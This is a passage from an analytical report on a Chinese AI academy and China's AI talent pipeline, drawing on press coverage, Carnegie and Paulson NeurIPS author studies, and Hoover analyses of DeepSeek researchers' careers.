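It is also unclear whether surveys of Chinese AI safety work mention the academy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) studies the China AI Safety and Development Association, and its summary doesn't name the academy. The academy would be an unlikely subject for the paper, since its best-known projects are in biology, medicine and robotics.

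### Could universities have built it themselves?

Gai and Yu (2025) make the supporters' case in *China's AI and global industry shift*, an opinion article for the state broadcaster CGTN. They describe a growing gap between conventional AI teaching and work that combines AI with other fields. American universities have responded with "AI+X" programmes, such as a law degree at Berkeley that focuses on AI. China has such programmes too, but Gai and Yu argue that it has gone further by founding institutions, such as the academy, to try out new ways of teaching. They credit the Zhongguancun institute with shortening the time between a research result and its use.

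Gai and Yu base their account of the teaching on Liu Tie-Yan's slogan, the "six extremes". Research should be extreme in its fundamentals, applications and mixing of disciplines, while training should be extreme in its classics, frontiers and practicality. Students have limited hours, so some of these aims must get less time, but Gai and Yu don't discuss which. They mention difficulties only in general terms, such as fitting in with the existing education system. Gai is a professor both at the academy and at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the universities that train students with it, so the article is closer to the academy's own view than to an outside assessment.

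Gai and Yu don't go as far as saying that universities could not have built something similar. Supporters need that claim to justify a new institution, because otherwise the money could have gone to the universities.

*中国在推动大学发展方面的新动向* (Zha, 2025) gives this view some support. Qiang Zha, an education scholar at York University in Canada and a critic of China's university system, argues that China spent two decades rewarding its universities for research. They overtook American universities in scientific papers around 2018, and seven of the top ten institutions in the 2024 Nature Index, a ranking by research output, were Chinese. But Zha argues that the training of students suffered because money and attention went to research. If he is right, there is a good case for an institution whose main task is training. The state could reach far more students, though, by changing what it rewards universities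 for.

Guangming Daily's *专业相加，如何加出育人实效* (2026) describes how universities are pairing AI with subjects from ecology to accounting in double bachelor's degrees. At Harbin Engineering University, a degree in mathematics and AI needs only 16 more credits than the ordinary mathematics degree, because staff redesigned the content instead of adding two timetables together. Another programme there pairs AI with sociology and, like the academy, uses problems from research teams. Staff told the newspaper that the hard part is combining two subjects properly.

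These programmes are for undergraduates and each combine only two fields. The academy puts doctoral students from more than 50 fields into shared projects, which would be much harder for a few deans to arrange. Still, leading universities can also found ambitious institutes. In July 2026 Omar Yaghi, a winner of the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry, left Berkeley to lead a new institute for AI in chemistry and materials at Tsinghua, according to The Wire China's *Tsinghua's Central Role in China's AI Revolution* (2026).

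The academy is one of several attempts to get round the established universities. Caixin's *China's Billion-Dollar Bet on a New Breed of Elite University* (2025) describes a group of richly funded "new-style research universities", including one in the southern city of Dongguan. On this evidence, universities could probably have built much of what the academy offers, but more slowly and with more resistance from departments.

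### Breakthroughs at a price

Hope (2025), in *Talent Policies Drive Tech Race While Party Courts Sinologists*, expects China's policies to produce both breakthroughs and waste. The article, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, discusses national policy and doesn't name the academy. According to Hope, the Party believes that the more talented people it trains, the faster China will reach the technological frontier. Several plans in 2025 therefore pushed schools and universities further towards science and technology. One province told its universities to cut 40% of their programmes, especially those unrelated to the province's main industries.

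Hope argues that as money and effort go into fewer subjects, more highly educated people will compete for fewer jobs. The Chinese term for this is *neijuan* (内卷, "involution"), exhausting competition in which everyone works harder and few are better off. Hope also sees harm to the rest of the education system, where reforms of vocational training have largely failed for lack of money and qualified teachers.

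Hope is mainly predicting from what has happened in other sectors, and admits that the effects of so much upheaval in universities are unclear. The academy takes about 330 new students a year, too few to flood a job market. It draws people from medicine and materials science into AI, which fits Hope's worry about a narrowing range of subjects, but many of them apply AI to the field they came from. The waste Hope describes would be more likely if many cities opened their own versions for prestige, without waiting to see whether the first ones worked.

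State pressure also affects how to read the academy's links with industry. Creemers, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Can China's universities power it to victory in the global AI race?*, argues that Chinese companies have a strong reason to help universities when the government asks, because they remember the heavy regulation and antitrust cases that hit technology giants in the late 2010s. He adds that the state tries harder than Western governments to make things easy for companies. The academy's 19 joint research bodies with companies would be stronger evidence of commercial demand if companies could refuse without risk.

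### The human cost, and whether it applies to the academy

The most personal criticism is Zilan Qian's *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in November 2025. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, went to elite schools in Hangzhou and writes mostly about the stages before the doctorate. The article doesn't name the academy. Hope takes some of the evidence on harm to people from Qian's article, so the two critics are not fully independent.

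Qian argues that the system produces outstanding people by starting with enormous numbers of pupils and losing most of them. At Qian's middle school, the coding team picked more than 100 of 650 pupils for its first round, and about 15 remained two years later. At high school, at least 400 pupils trained for the science Olympiads, fewer than 30 might reach the national stage, and fewer than five joined a national team. Those who dropped out late had lost time they needed to prepare for the ordinary university entrance examination.

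The pressure continues during the doctorate. Computer science students at Zhejiang University, for example, must publish at least two journal papers as first author, one of them in a highly ranked journal. Qian also cites a study of 130 confirmed suicides in Chinese academic and scientific circles from the 1990s to 2024, which found that work and academic pressure was a factor in 53%.

Qian accepts that the system can keep producing top AI researchers, at least until China's population shrinks drastically, but criticizes it as too harmful and inefficient. The evidence for this is uneven, because Qian's schools were unusually competitive and many classmates who left the track did well elsewhere, some at Oxford, Cambridge or in finance. Without comparable suicide rates for other groups, the suicides can't show how much of the harm comes from the talent system. Qian's better evidence of inefficiency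 is a 2021 study of science and engineering students, which found that those at elite Chinese universities gained a lot in critical thinking and academic skills over four years, while average students elsewhere gained almost nothing and often got worse.

One of the worst features of this system is that an Olympiad pupil who drops out late has no university place to fall back on. The academy's candidates already have places at partner universities, so those who fail the contests can carry on with their doctorates. The academy also judges research by its effects rather than the number of papers, although a student may still have to meet the partner university's publication rules to graduate.

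But the contests come very late, after years of examinations have removed most of the people whom a different kind of test might have found. Candidates must also pass tests of coding and mathematical ability, according to China Education Daily, so the contests only supplement conventional selection. In the first contest, assessors watch how each candidate begins and works through a hard problem, and also judge the answer. This is probably a better way to choose researchers than an examination, but it can't help anyone whom the system rejected at 15.

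Qian's criticism applies more directly to the academy's school for teenagers. Qin Tao told Science and Technology Daily that the school should train people who can innovate, not people who are good at examinations, and that written tests are a poor way to find talent in AI. Qian would probably agree with that much. However, Beijing Youth Daily reported that the pupils spend more than 100 days a year at the academy on top of ordinary school. Some have won medals at an international AI Olympiad. If a place there starts to help with university admission, ambitious parents will treat it as another competition to prepare for.

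### Does the academy show that China can train top researchers at home?

The academy's early results make good publicity for training students in China, but they would support the policy only if the academy attracted the best students, gave them something their universities wouldn't, turned them into leading researchers, and kept them in the country.

The academy recruits from a strong pool, but there is little evidence on whether it gets the best students in that pool. The Shanghai Innovation Institute has published how many people applied to its camps, while press coverage of the academy gives only the number it admitted. Because the students were already going to do doctorates in China, the academy has mostly moved talent between Chinese institutions. It might keep some undergraduates from going abroad, but nobody has published evidence of this.

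Two students' cases are better evidence that the academy adds something. Zhang Boya, who helped start the breast surgery project, was a medical student at Nankai University who had not specialised in AI and knew little about mechanical engineering. China Education Daily suggests that an AI school with conventional admissions might never have considered Zhang. Li Qiuyi, who built the genome model Carbon there, was allowed to fail on a risky, long-term project. But the academy chose these examples, and they don't show how typical students do. A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly missed a place with students who narrowly got in, since the two groups would be about equally able.

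It is too early to know whether the academy produces leading researchers. Its first students arrived in September 2024, and a Chinese doctorate normally takes at least three years. Staff who had trained elsewhere led its best-known scientific projects.

The leaders' years at Microsoft are mixed evidence for training AI researchers in China. Liu studied at Tsinghua and joined the company in 2003, according to Wikipedia's *Tie-Yan Liu*. Because Microsoft's Asian laboratory is in Beijing, a researcher could reach the top of the field while living in China, but an American company provided the laboratory. He Kaiming, who studied at Tsinghua and then in Hong Kong, also worked there and co-invented ResNet, a way of training very deep neural networks that most modern AI systems use. He is now at MIT and Google DeepMind, so researchers who start their careers in Beijing can still leave China.

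### Where leading Chinese researchers train and work

The academy has no track record yet of keeping its graduates in China, but there are good figures for Chinese researchers in general. Most of these figures come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submitted papers. In September 2026 Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the largest recent study, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. Ifeng's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) reports that the study covered 10,280 authors from the 2025 conference. Nearly 60% had taken their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. Of those with Chinese first degrees, 69% were working in China, up from 57% in 2022.

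The table compares that study with an older series from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. The institute's 2019 sample was much smaller, with 675 authors from 175 randomly chosen papers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the older figures, and *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* (The Information) gives Carnegie's figures.

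| Where NeurIPS authors worked | 2019 (Paulson) | 2022 (Paulson) | 2022 (Carnegie) | 2025 (Carnegie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11% | 28% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 59% | 42% | 46.4% | 34.2% |

The two series differ on the American share in 2022, so the exact size of the fall since then is uncertain, but both show China catching up quickly. The Economist's analysis of the 2025 conference found that 51% of authors had started out in China, several points below Carnegie's figure. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70% stay, which is closer to Carnegie's estimate. The NeurIPS data also cover only people who publish, and American companies keep much of their most advanced work private, so the American share may be too low.

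Carnegie's figures also suggest that almost all the leading researchers in China took their first degrees there. Nearly 60% of authors took their first degrees in China, and 69% of those work there now. That group makes up about 41% of all authors, which is the same as the share of all authors who work in China. Recruitment from abroad has evidently brought in few foreigners. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one had made the opposite move.

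Returning emigrants probably explain only a small part of China's rise. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who were at American institutions in 2019. Of these, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The sample is small and leaves out anyone who arrived in the United States after 2019. The ten included some very influential people, such as Yang Zhilin, who founded the AI company Moonshot. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute points out that returning researchers also bring tacit knowledge, such as how to recognise the most useful research questions.

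Two studies of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American competitors in January 2025, look more closely at individual careers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. Only 24% had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there.

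A year later, *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), published by the Hoover Institution at Stanford, extended the analysis to seven papers and 356 authors. The researchers found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share for all 356 authors could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, depending on where the other 85 had worked.

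Experience abroad was more common among DeepSeek's most important researchers. Only 10 of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had entirely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with any American affiliation were also the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each. Some of that difference may come from age, since older researchers have had more time to travel and collect citations. Even so, DeepSeek's success doesn't show that China could have done as well without American universities and laboratories.

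In *Driving AI Excellence*, a National University of Singapore briefing, Zhao (2025) describes DeepSeek as a success for China's universities, which have expanded their AI programmes and worked more closely with industry. DeepSeek's success is good evidence for training AI talent at home, but it weakens the case that China needed the academy. The academy opened only four months before DeepSeek released R1, so it can't have trained the people who built the model.

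Western analysts mostly use the same figures to argue about American policy. Ma, for example, wants the United States to lift the restrictions it placed on Chinese graduate students during Donald Trump's first term, because American AI depends heavily on Chinese researchers. Fifteen per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to the Economist analysis that ifeng cites. China's best graduates still have attractive offers abroad.

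Of Chinese-educated authors, 69% already work in China, so the academy would have to keep a larger share of its graduates in the country to do better than Chinese universities as a whole. Its start-ups might help, because a founder with investors and customers in Beijing has more reason to stay than a new graduate choosing between job offers. But its leaders also select for ambition and skill with AI, and foreign companies pay very well for both.
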